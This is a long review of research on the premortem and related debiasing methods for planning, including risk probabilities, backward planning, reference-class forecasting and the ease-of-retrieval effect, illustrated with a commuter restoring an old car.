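McDermott (2023) saw a smaller example at a class Klein taught in 2022. Klein let the audience read the agenda and asked for questions or comments about the plan, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events but had explained them away, and only later realised that the silence was part of the lesson.

Klein believes that the same reluctance weakens ordinary risk reviews. Leaders and the people who wrote the plan would like to hear that nothing serious is wrong. Red teams, groups of outsiders whose job is to attack the plan, have less reason to hold back, but they are expensive and seldom meet more than once.

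The two explanations lead to different advice for people who plan alone. A premortem should help the commuter at her kitchen table as much as it helps a team if it works by treating failure as certain, but she gains little if it works by giving people permission to criticise, because nobody was stopping her from criticising her own plan. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having team members write unsigned lists. They would have nothing to fear from voicing doubts anonymously, so any advantage that a premortem still had over asking "What might go wrong?" would have to come from how people think about the failure.

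### What the "30%" figure measured

Klein writes that imagining a future event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". He credits this figure, which descriptions of the premortem often cite, to 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, who called the method prospective hindsight.

In *The premortem*, a review of the evidence, Collins explains that Mitchell and her colleagues compared people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred with people who considered that it might occur. The first group gave about 30% more reasons, but the researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. If the commuter would normally think of six things that could go wrong with the car, she might now think of eight. The two extra reasons might be likely faults, such as a broken timing belt or rust, or unlikely events,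 such as a falling tree. She would therefore not necessarily foresee more of the faults the car goes on to develop, although Klein's wording would lead her to expect that.

*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* (2026), which describes work to help patients at a community health centre stop smoking, presents the 30% as a gain in how accurately people identify future outcomes. This is a much larger claim than that people write longer lists, because it would make prospective hindsight a way of forecasting. Mitchell and her colleagues were more cautious. The Journal of Accountancy quotes them as writing that looking back on a future event "might improve decision-making".

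It also matters which part of the instruction produced the extra reasons. "The plan has failed" puts the failure in the past and makes it certain, while "the plan might fail" does neither. A question can have one of these features without the other. "The car will break down next year. Why?" makes the failure certain but puts it in the future. "Your cousin bought a car last year and may have had trouble with it. What might have gone wrong?" is about the past but leaves the trouble uncertain.

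Summaries of the 1989 study attribute its result to certainty. Collins describes the contrast as between a certain event and a possible one. According to an unsigned online guide, also called *The pre-mortem*, people who imagined a certain outcome gave more reasons, and more specific ones. If certainty explains the result, the term "prospective hindsight" is misleading because it emphasizes looking back. The crystal ball would then only make the failure easier to accept as a fact, and the commuter could skip imagining December and tell herself that the car will fail.

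### Whether people name more risks, and better ones

Almost any instruction to think about failure should produce more reasons than no instruction, so it is more useful to compare the premortem with another deliberate search for problems. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared it with a worst-case scenario method. In one experiment, 72 people individually evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons or solutions they produced. In another, 82 people evaluated a complicated and unfamiliar plan, some alone and some in groups, and those who did a premortem gave more reasons than those who used the worst-case method.

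People making a decision are usually judging a plan of their own, as the 72 were, so the first result is more relevant to them. With so few people, though, a modest advantage could easily have gone undetected. The two methods led people to different kinds of reasons in both experiments, so using both might produce a wider range than using either alone.

A comparison with brainstorming gives better evidence on the quality of the risks. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's dissertation at George Washington University, tested whether the premortem could help teams find black swans, meaning unprecedented, hard-to-predict and possibly catastrophic events. In the experiment, as Collins describes it, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. Every team then had 45 minutes to find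 the risks in the same plan and recommend changes to it. The plan was to add a proximity fuse, which sets off a torpedo near its target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact.

Senior faculty members, who did not know which technique a team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. A risk had to score above 70 on both to count as a "quality" risk, so teams could not do well by listing wild or obvious ideas. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks. The researchers had based the plan on a real case, and according to the panel, the premortem teams were also better at naming the serious problems that the people in that case had missed.

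This is the closest anyone has come to testing what Klein's version of the 30% figure implies, because the real case shows that some of the risks were worth worrying about. But it is only one case, and 101 people in teams of that size make between 17 and 25 teams. With only about ten teams on each side of the comparison, one unusually good engineer could have made a visible difference.

### Whether people become less sure of the plan

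Several experiments have tested how imagining failure affects confidence in a plan. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 university students assess a plan for locking down during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The five conditions included the premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to Collins, students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons or only cons. Koriat and colleagues' work suggested that listing only cons might have a larger effect than listing both. In this experiment the two kinds of list seem to have had similar effects, and treating the failure as certain made more difference than leaving out the pros.

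The students then thought of ways to improve the plan, and confidence rose most in the premortem group. Finding specific faults and seeing how to fix them may have reassured that group. But its confidence had also fallen furthest, so it had the most room to recover. Klein, one of the researchers, was testing his own method.

Keysor and colleagues tested whether people have to imagine a failure, or whether looking back vividly from any imagined future would have the same effect. They gave 53 students a short plan for handling a possible security breach, in which users had five days to change their email password or lose access to the university network. One group did a premortem, imagining that the plan had completely failed and giving reasons. Another did a "promortem", imagining that the plan had completely succeeded and giving reasons. A control group did an unrelated task. The students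 rated their confidence in the plan from 0 to 100 before and after. Confidence fell more in the premortem group than in the other two (p = 0.024, d = 0.81), and only the premortem group differed from the control group. Since the promortem also involved looking back on a certain outcome, the drop in confidence must have come from explaining a failure in particular.

A second experiment, with 43 students, compared doing a premortem alone with doing one in a group, and found no significant difference in confidence. Keysor and colleagues take this as a sign that working in groups did no harm. But with so few students, the experiment had about a one in four chance of missing a difference as large as the one in the first experiment. It also provides little evidence about permission to criticise, because nobody in these groups had written the plan or worked for the person who had, so nobody had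 a reason to keep quiet.

None of these results shows that people's confidence became more accurate. Suppose ten commuters each buy a car with a 90% chance of lasting the year, and each correctly estimates that chance. After a premortem, they all lower their estimates to 75%. An experimenter would record a fall of 15 points, which looks like successful debiasing, even though about nine of the ten cars would still last the year. Lower confidence is an improvement only when people were too confident to begin with. People are often too confident about their own plans, but the students had only read someone else's plan for changing a password.

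### Blaming luck and the weather

The largest experiments on the premortem have also found a side effect. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. In the first study, 937 people predicted the results of basketball playoffs. In the second, 708 people made predictions for fantasy football, a game scored on the performances of real athletes. In the third, 615 people set a health goal, and in the pilot, 85 people solved anagrams.

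After making a prediction or setting a goal, participants gave at least two reasons for an outcome. The outcome was bad in a premortem, good in a "preparade" and not specified as either in a "preflection". Each study compared three conditions, and some included a control group that did nothing. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by researching the teams or changing a prediction, and they reported how well they expected to do.

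People who did a premortem were less confident, especially compared with those who did a preparade, which means imagining success. Part of that gap may have come from the preparade raising confidence, as the explanation bias would predict. The premortem group also gave a larger share of reasons outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. Gandhi and colleagues call this a self-serving attribution bias, since it lets people expect a failure without expecting it to be their fault.

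Whether blaming bad luck is an error depends on the task. Someone who wrongly predicts basketball results may well have been unlucky, because players get injured and the predictor can't influence that. Bad luck is a less likely explanation for a missed health goal, because people have a good deal of control over whether they go for a run. People mentioned luck less when explaining a success than when explaining a failure, which is a sign of self-serving bias, because if luck decides basketball predictions, it should decide the successful ones as well.

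The commuter might list only causes that she can do nothing about, such as an unusually harsh winter and a dishonest garage, and leave out that she never had the car inspected. She could mark the causes that she could have prevented and, if there are none, start again by assuming that the failure was her own fault. Nobody seems to have tested this method.

A team might correct the problem without extra instruction, since people probably see a colleague's mistakes more quickly than their own. Participants in Gandhi and colleagues' studies worked on their own predictions and goals, so they had no colleagues to point out their mistakes and did not need permission to speak. Although the studies are a good test of what a premortem does for one person, they are a poor test of Klein's full procedure.

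### Better plans and better results

Gallop's experiment is again the main evidence that premortems lead to better plans. The expert panel also scored each team's recommended changes for creativity and usefulness, and the premortem teams produced more effective ones. However, Gallop reports that the premortem was superior in three of the hypothesis tests, which implies that it was not superior in others.

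A plan can also become safer without becoming better. The commuter could avoid every failure on her list by staying at home, but she wouldn't get to work. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommend premortems for national security strategies, but warn that some participants may use them to water down a strategy or to drag out the process in the hope of removing every risk. A plan with very little risk may also have little to gain.

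The officials also worry that the press or Congress will hear they have been listing the ways a strategy could fail, so they have held their premortems quietly, within a trusted group and without a written record. That makes sense in government, but without a record they can't follow Klein's advice to reread the list every few months, and it is hard for anyone to check later whether the imagined failures happened.

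Most claims about results are personal accounts. Klein writes that the algorithm project was later highly successful. Miller took part in about two dozen reviews of military concepts and says the reviewers "never failed to learn something new" from a premortem. There is no reason to doubt either account, but people who promote a method tend to remember the times it worked, and a team can learn something new without performing any better.

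Only one experiment measured how well people carried out their plans. In *Premortem light* (2016), 48 cadets training to be army officers at Michigan Tech worked in small teams to complete six unfamiliar tasks on a challenge course. Each team used a shortened premortem for half the tasks and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans and significantly fewer errors, and took no more time overall. A later report, apparently of the same experiment, lists 52 cadets and also describes fewer fouls with no extra time.

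Every team used both methods, so differences between strong and weak teams cannot explain the result. But the cadets knew when they were trying something new and may have taken more care, and there were only about a dozen teams if each had four members. The teams also fixated less on one approach when they used the premortem. Klein intended the exercise for finding risks, and it mainly targets optimism, but it may also make people less attached to their first idea, which is the purpose of the options and drawback prompts.

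Gandhi and colleagues' studies point the other way. Participants could act on what they had thought of, but those who had done a premortem improved their results no more than the others did. The side effect might explain this, since people can do little about bad luck, but the researchers did not test this. It may also matter that the cadets had to carry out their plan within minutes, as a team, whereas the people predicting basketball results could only look up more facts.

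Since then, use of the premortem seems to have grown faster than the evidence for it. The health centre project asked staff to imagine that a new routine for helping smokers had failed at their clinic, but it used their answers to design the routine, not to test the premortem. *Tackling upcoming projects* (2023) reports an experiment on a related exercise, the event preview, in which a team discusses a coming project by starting from the outcome it wants and then considering the pitfalls on the way. Even if the event preview clearly worked, that would not show that a team should begin by imagining failure.

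## Putting probabilities on risks and using them in the estimate

A list of risks changes a forecast only when someone works out how much the risks add to it. Suppose the commuter turns down her colleague's car, takes the train for now, and decides to restore her old car herself. She expects the job to take 200 hours if nothing goes wrong. A premortem turns up three risks: a 30% chance that the floor has rusted and needs 60 hours of welding, a 20% chance that the engine needs rebuilding, which would take 100 hours, and a 10% chance that she has to replace all the wiring, which would take 200.

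### From a list of risks to a number of hours

To find the average effect of a risk, she multiplies the delay by its probability. Adding the three results to the original 200 hours gives

200 + (0.3 × 60) + (0.2 × 100) + (0.1 × 200) = 200 + 18 + 20 + 20 = 258.

If she restored many such cars, they would take 258 hours each on average, although no single car would take exactly that long. Suppose the risks are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the chance of the others. For any one car, the chance that none of them happens is then 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4%, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one does.

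| What goes wrong | Total hours | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 50.4% |
| Floor | 260 | 21.6% |
| Engine | 300 | 12.6% |
| Floor and engine | 360 | 5.4% |
| Wiring | 400 | 5.6% |
| Floor and wiring | 460 | 2.4% |
| Engine and wiring | 500 | 1.4% |
| All three | 560 | 0.6% |

The right number depends on how she will use it. If she is deciding whether the restoration is worth the work, she should use the average, 258 hours. If she is promising to drive a friend to a wedding in the car, she needs a number she will probably not exceed. She has about an 85% chance of finishing within 300 hours and a 90% chance of finishing within 360.

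But if someone asks how long the job will *most likely* take, the correct answer is still 200 hours, because no other total is nearly as probable. If she added a fourth risk, such as a 20% chance of losing 150 hours to a botched paint job, the average would rise to 288 hours but the most likely total would still be 200. She can therefore search hard for risks, judge every probability correctly, and give the same estimate as someone who never thought about risks.

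People often ask for the most likely time and then treat the answer as an average. Here that would leave them 58 hours short, an overrun of 29%. Surveys cited in Jørgensen's *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions* typically find that software projects overrun by about 30% on average. Some of that could come from people correctly estimating the most likely time when the average was needed, especially as his experiments suggest that professionals who estimate the "most likely" effort assume nearly ideal conditions.

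The 200 hours must exclude the listed risks, or she will count them twice. She may also underestimate the probabilities. If each were twice as high, the average would be 316 hours. People also tend to overlook whatever is missing from a list, as the mechanics did with the fault tree, so 258 is probably too low even if her three probabilities are right.

Whether the risks are independent affects the chance of a disaster but not the average. Suppose the car spent years in a damp garage, and in such cars the wiring is bad only if the engine is also bad, and the engine is bad only if the floor has rusted. Each risk keeps its own probability, so the average is still 258 hours. But the chance that nothing goes wrong rises from 50% to 70%, and the chance that everything goes wrong rises from 0.6% to 10%. So when she writes down a risk, she should also ask what else would probably go wrong at the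 same time.

### Writing a pessimistic scenario and then ignoring it

People who are not asked to do this arithmetic seem to leave risks out of their estimates. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000) asked 81 students to pick an assignment due within three weeks and describe how they would finish it. Some described a realistic course of events, some the best case and some the worst. Each student then said when they would finish if that scenario came true, and when they thought they would actually finish.

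The worst-case scenarios contained almost six problems on average, such as a computer crash that destroyed all the data. The realistic ones contained about half a problem on average and looked much more like the best case. Students who had written a worst case said that they would finish 0.7 days after the deadline if it happened. Yet they expected to finish 1.4 days before the deadline, which was not significantly different from the forecasts of students who had written realistic scenarios (1.1 days) or best cases (1.5). Across all the students, the average forecast was 1.35 days early, but the average finish was almost exactly at the deadline. None expected to miss it, but 20% did.

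A worst case may be too extreme to take seriously, so in the second experiment 109 students wrote three scenarios without being told to be pessimistic. After writing the first, they imagined that things had turned out differently and wrote a second, then repeated this for a third. They based their final forecasts on the first scenario and ignored the others. Among the 92 students who later reported when they had finished, the average forecast was 1.79 days early, while the third scenario implied finishing 0.94 days early. They actually finished 0.98 days early. The students had rated the third scenario the least plausible, at about 3 out of 10.

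The third experiment varied the order of the best and worst cases and added a control group that wrote no scenarios. Neither the forecasts nor their accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Students who wrote the worst case first expected to finish 1.2 days early, compared with about 2 days in the other two groups. With about 33 students in each group and widely varying answers, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size. Newby-Clark and colleagues argue that their samples were large enough, because later experiments with samples of similar size found effects. But the clearest of those effects was a 15-day gap, which is much easier to detect than a gap of less than one day.

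That gap comes from two experiments on tax returns. About five weeks before the Canadian deadline of 30 April, 98 students each wrote a scenario about completing their own return, supposedly for a study of how people detect exaggeration. In the optimistic scenarios they posted it on 2 April, and in the pessimistic ones on the last day. The researchers told some students to make the scenario plausible and others to make it implausible. The students then predicted when they would actually finish. Another 98 students each read one of the scenarios, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer had finished.

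| Scenario | Writer's own forecast (days before deadline) | Reader's forecast (days before deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, plausible | 19.5 | 24.3 |
| Optimistic, implausible | 11.9 | 18.8 |
| Pessimistic, plausible | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Pessimistic, implausible | 15.8 | 9.3 |

Writers expected to finish later when their optimistic scenario was implausible, but the plausibility of their pessimistic scenario made no difference to their predictions. Readers took the pessimistic scenarios seriously. Newby-Clark and colleagues conclude that people disregard pessimistic scenarios about their own tasks because they want to finish early, a wish that readers don't share. They acknowledge that writers also knew more about their own circumstances, which could explain part of the difference.

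A friend may not turn the commuter's list into a better forecast than she would herself. Readers of pessimistic scenarios guessed that the writers had finished 6 days before the deadline, but they had actually finished 13 days before it. Readers of optimistic scenarios guessed 20 days, but the true figure was 11. The writers' own forecasts were too early by only about 3 days on average. Readers believed the scenarios even though they knew the researchers had dictated how each one should turn out.

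The students' behaviour also has a less damning interpretation. A worst case in which six things go wrong together is very unlikely, just as there is only a 0.6% chance that all three of the commuter's risks happen. The students were right to call it implausible and not to use it as their forecast, but wrong to give no weight to it or to the milder problems it might have reminded them of. However, they were asked only for a single date, and someone who names the most likely date can expect to be late quite often. The commuter, for example, would exceed 200 hours about half the time. In the first four experiments, between 50% and 67% of students finished later than they had forecast, so some of them may have named the most likely date. This can't easily explain the students who missed a deadline that hardly anyone expected to miss.

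### Thinking about one's own risk factors

The calculation uses probabilities, and people may be optimistic about those too. Health researchers have tried to correct people's estimates of their own risks by telling them what makes an illness or accident more likely. Weinstein and Klein (2002), in *Resistance of Personal Risk Perceptions to Debiasing Interventions*, varied how they presented this information and found people's optimism hard to shift. They also describe other researchers' earlier attempts, some of which did not alter people's sense of risk, while others altered it too little to change what people did.

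Reviewing one's own behaviour can even lower the estimate of a risk. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, describe a 1991 study in which Gerrard, Gibbons and Warner asked women in the United States Marines to list every time they had had sex and what contraception they had used. These women gave lower estimates of their chance of an unplanned pregnancy than women who had not made the list, and lower than the actual rate among comparable Marines. Gerrard and her colleagues thought the list had mainly reminded the women of their precautions. Similarly, if the commuter goes through her car's history to judge the risk of engine trouble, she may remember the services she paid for and forget the one she skipped.

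Information about other people seems to help more. The teaching summary *Weinstein (1983)* describes a study of 88 psychology students. Those who rated themselves on a set of risk factors became more optimistic, while those who also learned how other students stood on those factors gave the most realistic estimates. *Media intervention program for reducing unrealistic optimism bias* describes a study by Weinstein in which people listed the factors that affected their chances and became less optimistic when they read other people's lists. This is probably because people give themselves credit for their own precautions and forget that others take them too.

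The evidence is mixed. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also cite an early study by Weinstein in which thinking about one's own risky behaviour reduced optimism. The effect probably depends on whether a person concentrates on the risks or on the precautions. The risk prompt covers only what could go wrong, which should help, but it can't stop the commuter from thinking about her safeguards while she chooses a probability.

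### Breaking the task into parts

People can also lengthen their estimates without considering risks, by listing the parts of a task before estimating the whole. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) cites a 2004 finding by Kruger and Evans that this made people underestimate less, because people who think of a task as a whole forget some of its steps. If the commuter breaks the restoration into steps, she is more likely to remember that she has to strip out the seats before welding the floor and put them back afterwards.

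Other studies of the method have had mixed results. Wiese and colleagues cite one study with a similar benefit and two in which similar methods did not help. Breaking a task up appears to have less effect when the task has few parts, when the parts are easy, or when the task is far in the future. In one study, asking people for a detailed and concrete plan made their predictions more optimistic.

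Forgotten steps differ from risks because the commuter will certainly have to do them. They are missing from the 200 hours she started from, and a list of risks won't correct that. A list of steps won't include the rust, so she needs both lists.

She also has to add up the parts correctly. Suppose she divides the work into ten steps, each of which will most likely take 20 hours but has an independent 20% chance of taking 40. The most likely times add up to 200 hours, but she will finish in 200 hours only if all ten steps go smoothly, which has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of happening. The average total is 240 hours, which is also the most likely total because the delays are all the same size. So even someone who wants the most likely time for the whole job should not add up the most likely times for its parts.

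### Planning backwards from the deadline

Another method is to plan backwards, from the finished task through the steps to the present. Project managers often recommend it, and Wiese and colleagues ran what they describe as its first experimental test. They told some participants to plan backwards and others to plan forwards, and did not tell a third group which direction to plan in. Everyone then predicted how long before the deadline they would finish.

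| Study | Participants | Task | Backward | Forward | No direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 students | Getting ready for an imagined date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 2 | 136 students | An imagined 12-page paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 3 | 147 students | A real project of their own | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 4 | 187 online workers | A real project of their own | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

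In all four studies, backward planners expected to finish significantly closer to the deadline than the other two groups combined. The effect seems reliable, but its cause is less clear. Wiese and colleagues suggest that people usually imagine their plans going smoothly, and that planning in an unfamiliar order interrupts this and helps them notice obstacles. Backward planners did expect more obstacles in the first two studies, but not in the last two, which used real projects.

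Anchoring would also explain the result. Someone who plans backwards begins at the deadline and may not move far enough away from it. Backward planners also expected to start significantly later in the first and last studies, and they did not expect to spend significantly more hours on the work in any of the four. Their whole schedule had shifted towards the deadline, as anchoring would cause. If anchoring is the cause, planning backwards would lengthen estimates even for people who did not underestimate to begin with, and would lengthen them far too much when the deadline is generous.

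Only the fourth study compared predictions with what happened. Two weeks later, 125 participants reported that they had finished. Among them, backward planners had been too optimistic by an average of 0.2 days, compared with 1.9 days for forward planners and 1.2 days for the group given no direction. Wiese and colleagues attribute this improvement to later predictions, but among the people who finished, about half of it came from backward planners completing their projects earlier than the others. Neither the difference in predictions nor the difference in completion times was significant on its own, so the study doesn't show whether the method made predictions more realistic or led people to finish sooner.

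The comparison also leaves out 36 people who answered the follow-up but had not finished their projects, although these all had a firm deadline within those two weeks. They were probably among the most over-optimistic participants, so the true bias was likely larger in every group. The average effect that Wiese and colleagues calculate across the four studies is also doubtful, because their table gives nearly identical figures for the first and fourth studies, presumably by mistake.

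The fourth study is more useful to anyone listing risks. Participants predicted that their projects would take 17.4 hours of work, and the projects took 17.3, but people started and finished later than planned because they had other things to do and put off what they didn't feel like doing. The commuter's three risks all concern extra work on the car. If she plans on ten hours a week, she will expect the 258 hours of work to take about 26 weeks, but they will take about 32 if visitors, colds and tired evenings leave her only eight. Her list should therefore include whatever might keep her out of the garage.

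### Asking how long similar projects took

The commuter could look at how other people's car restorations went instead of imagining what could go wrong with hers. Researchers call this reference-class forecasting. She chooses a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, finds out how those cases turned out, and uses the spread of results to predict her own.

Suppose a club for owners of old cars has records of 20 restorations, each with the owner's first estimate and the final total. On average the work took 1.4 times as long as the owner expected, and in 16 of the 20 cases it took no more than 1.7 times as long. Applying these ratios to her 200 hours gives an average of 280 hours and about an 80% chance of finishing within 340. She doesn't have to name any risks, because the totals already reflect the effects of rust, bad wiring, lazy weekends and problems she would never have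 thought of.

She must apply these ratios to the same kind of estimate that the owners made. If their first estimates ignored risks, she should multiply 200, because 258 already includes the risks and multiplying it would count them twice. She can also use records to put a probability on one item in her list. If 6 of the 20 owners had to rebuild the engine, 30% is a better figure than her guess of 20%.

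People do not naturally do this. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. They based their predictions on a plan for the task and paid little attention to their past experience. When they did think of earlier delays, they explained them away as irrelevant. The commuter might say that her last repair took a whole weekend only because the shop sent the wrong part.

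In one of those studies, people worked out when they would finish if they finished as they usually did with similar tasks, and described how that might happen. Wiese and colleagues report that these people's predictions were unbiased. Newby-Clark and colleagues point out that the study can't show whether people improved because they considered their past or because they wrote a less hopeful scenario. Considering the past seems the more likely cause, since writing scenarios alone did not help in Newby-Clark and colleagues' own experiments.

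Wiese and colleagues report that tests support reference-class forecasting as a way to reduce time and cost overruns in large construction projects. The tests they cite come from Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues, who also advocate the method. Overruns are also an imperfect measure of success, because raising the estimate shrinks the overrun even if the project takes just as long, and raising it too far would remove overruns altogether.

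The main practical difficulty is choosing the class. Wiese and colleagues think that people can readily identify a set of comparable projects only in relatively rare cases. The commuter could use restorations of the same model, all amateur restorations, or her own earlier repairs, and each might give a different estimate. A narrow class resembles her project more closely but has fewer cases. If restoration times typically vary by 100 hours around their average, an average based on 3 cars is uncertain by about 58 hours (100 divided by the square root of 3), and one based on 60 cars by about 13.

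Optimism can also influence the choice of reference class. Someone who has explained away her own past delays can explain away a whole class by saying those owners were less careful or had worse cars. It would help to settle on the class before looking at its results. Records can also give too favorable a picture, because owners who gave up halfway may never have reported a total. Records reflect problems she wouldn't think to put on a list of risks. But her list can include what is special about this car, such as its years in a damp garage, which the records leave out. If the estimates from the records and the list differ widely, she should find out why before relying on either.

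### Whether the usual measures show optimism at all

Missed deadlines are clear evidence of over-optimism. Much of the other evidence, including Weinstein's 1980 study, comes from people comparing their own chances with an average person's. In 2011 the psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that a group with perfectly accurate beliefs could look optimistic in such comparisons.

Suppose 10 people in every 100 will get a certain disease, and everyone knows whether they will. Ninety people have a 0% chance, which is 10 points below the average of 10%, and ten have a 100% chance, which is 90 points above it, so the differences cancel out. But researchers often ask for answers on a short scale from −3 ("much less likely than most people") to +3 ("much more likely"). If everyone answers truthfully, ninety people choose −3 and ten choose +3. The average is −2.4, which makes the group look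 very optimistic even though nobody is wrong.

Small samples cause a similar problem. If an illness affects 1% of people, there is a 74% chance (0.99^30) that nobody in a group of 30 will get it. All 30 would then be right to say that they were less likely than average to get it. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are, so those with good information about their own risk can seem optimistic only because they overestimate everyone else's. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd report that in studies with data on actual risks, the bias seemed to come more from people overestimating others' risk than from underestimating their own.

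Pleasant events offer a test of Harris and Hahn's argument. If answers depend on how common an event is, people should seem pessimistic about rare good things, whereas wishful thinking should make them optimistic about all good things. Kruger and Burrus (2004), in *Egocentrism and Focalism in Unrealistic Optimism (and Pessimism)*, found optimism about common good events and rare bad ones, and pessimism about rare good events and common bad ones. They gave a psychological explanation, which is that people think about their own chances and forget that the average person's chances are similar, so anything common seems especially likely to happen to them.

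*Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), whose subtitle calls it an unsuccessful search for a bias caused by people's wishes, points to the same conclusion. In its corrected results, published as *Correction* (2017), participants rated themselves more likely than others to own their home (1.28), which they thought would happen to about 72% of people, and less likely than others to live past 90 (−0.45), which they thought would happen to about 23%. Both events are desirable, so wishful thinking should have made both ratings positive.

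James Shepperd, Weinstein and others replied in 2013 that these criticisms mainly affect one measure, the average of how a group's members compare themselves with other people. Optimism also shows up when researchers check people's forecasts against what happens. The students who expected to finish more than a day early but finished at the deadline were too optimistic, and that finding doesn't depend on a seven-point scale. The criticisms therefore weaken the case for a general optimism about life's misfortunes much more than the case for the planning fallacy.

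An exercise can appear to reduce optimism when it has only changed people's estimates of others' risk. Suppose a commuter thinks her car has a 10% chance of breaking down this year and the average driver's has a 30% chance. After a debiasing exercise, she still says 10% for her own car but lowers the average driver's chance to 15%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 5, so a researcher who measures only the gap would report success. But her estimate for her own car is the same, so her plans won't change.

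The gap between people's estimates of their own risk and the average person's can be a misleading measure of optimism. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd describe a study in which 48 American and 35 Danish students estimated, from 0 to 100, their own and the average student's risk of unplanned pregnancy, HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. The gap was 34.4 points among the Americans and 7.7 among the Danes, so the Americans appear more than four times as optimistic. But the Americans rated their own risk higher than the Danes did, at 12.6 on average against 6.0. Their gap was larger because they put the average student's risk at 47.0, against 13.6 among the Danes.

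The same doubt applies to some of the encouraging results on risk factors. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd note that participants in Weinstein's studies made a single comparison between themselves and other people, so we can't tell whether learning about other students made them more worried about themselves or less worried about everyone else. In the study of Marines, participants rated their own risk and other people's separately, and the list changed only the women's view of their own risk, in the wrong direction.

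A test of the risk prompt can avoid this problem by comparing participants' probabilities with actual outcomes, instead of asking them to rate themselves against the average person. Participants would write a probability beside each risk, and the researchers would later record which risks had occurred. If the probabilities were accurate, about one in five of the risks given a 20% chance should have occurred. If two in five did, the participants were too optimistic.

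## Why longer lists can make people more optimistic

Adding a risk to the list should raise the commuter's estimate or leave it unchanged. Yet in several experiments, people who looked for many risks ended up more optimistic than people who named only a few.

The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples of it come to mind. Suppose the commuter has to name ten ways in which restoring her car could overrun. She thinks of the rust, the engine and the wiring at once, but the seventh reason takes several minutes, and by the tenth she is listing unlikely problems such as power cuts. She may take this difficulty as a sign that there isn't much to worry about, since she would expect to think of reasons more easily if the project were likely to overrun. Listing ten reasons would then leave her more optimistic than listing three.

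Psychologists call this the ease-of-retrieval effect. Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues introduced it in an experiment published in 1991, which Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) describe in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* Participants listed either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, then rated how assertive they were. Those who listed twelve rated themselves lower, even though they had come up with twice as many examples. Schwarz's team concluded that people noticed how hard the task was and inferred that they couldn't be very assertive. In later experiments, the effect shrank or reversed when people could blame the difficulty on something else, such as music playing in the room.

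### Two reasons or ten, three or twelve

The first sign that debiasing can backfire came from research on hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, once they know how something turned out, that they could have predicted it. A common remedy is to ask them how else it might have turned out, which is a form of consider-the-opposite. In the 2002 paper *When Debiasing Backfires*, the psychologist Lawrence Sanna, Schwarz and a colleague asked people for either two or ten alternative outcomes, and those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias.

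Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, extended the idea to forecasts. They asked 227 psychology students about a real exam four weeks before it, a few minutes before it, or just after the students learned their grades. Some students first listed three or twelve things that might lead them to do well, others listed three or twelve that might lead them to do poorly, and a control group listed nothing. Students in a small pilot had found it easy to think of three and hard to think of twelve.

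The students questioned four weeks ahead predicted how many days they would spend studying and how many days before the exam they would finish. Sanna and Schwarz averaged the two answers into one score. Students questioned minutes before the exam reported what they had done, and those who had listed nothing scored only 0.3.

| What students listed four weeks before the exam | Average forecast (days) |
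|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.4 |
| Three ways to succeed | 4.7 |
| Twelve ways to succeed | 1.4 |
| Three ways to fail | 1.1 |
| Twelve ways to fail | 4.5 |

Listing three ways to fail removed most of the students' over-optimism, but students who listed twelve were as over-optimistic as those who listed none. Just before the exam, when confidence usually drops, the long list may have made students more optimistic. The control group rated their chance of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale, while students who had just listed twelve ways to fail rated it at 8.0. Sanna and Schwarz did not report a test of that difference.

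The study is weak evidence for such a striking claim. It split the students into 20 groups of about 11 each, and its published figures contain errors. Students asked for twelve thoughts wrote 9.9 on average, and those asked for three wrote 3.0. The test statistic reported for this difference implies a standard deviation of about 10 thoughts, but a group averaging 9.9 cannot have one above 4.6 if nobody wrote more than twelve. This error makes the difference look less certain than it was, so it may be careless reporting. Another error affects the conclusions. Among students who were unhappy with their grades, those asked for three ways to succeed or twelve ways to fail gave almost exactly the same ratings as those who listed nothing (6.7 and 6.6, against 6.6), but the text reports that these lists had a large effect.

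Another reason for doubt is that Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012, after another scientist found his data statistically implausible. By January 2013 journals had retracted eight of his papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013). The eighth was about how judgements of the past are affected by how easy thinking feels, and according to the retraction notice, its data were invalid.

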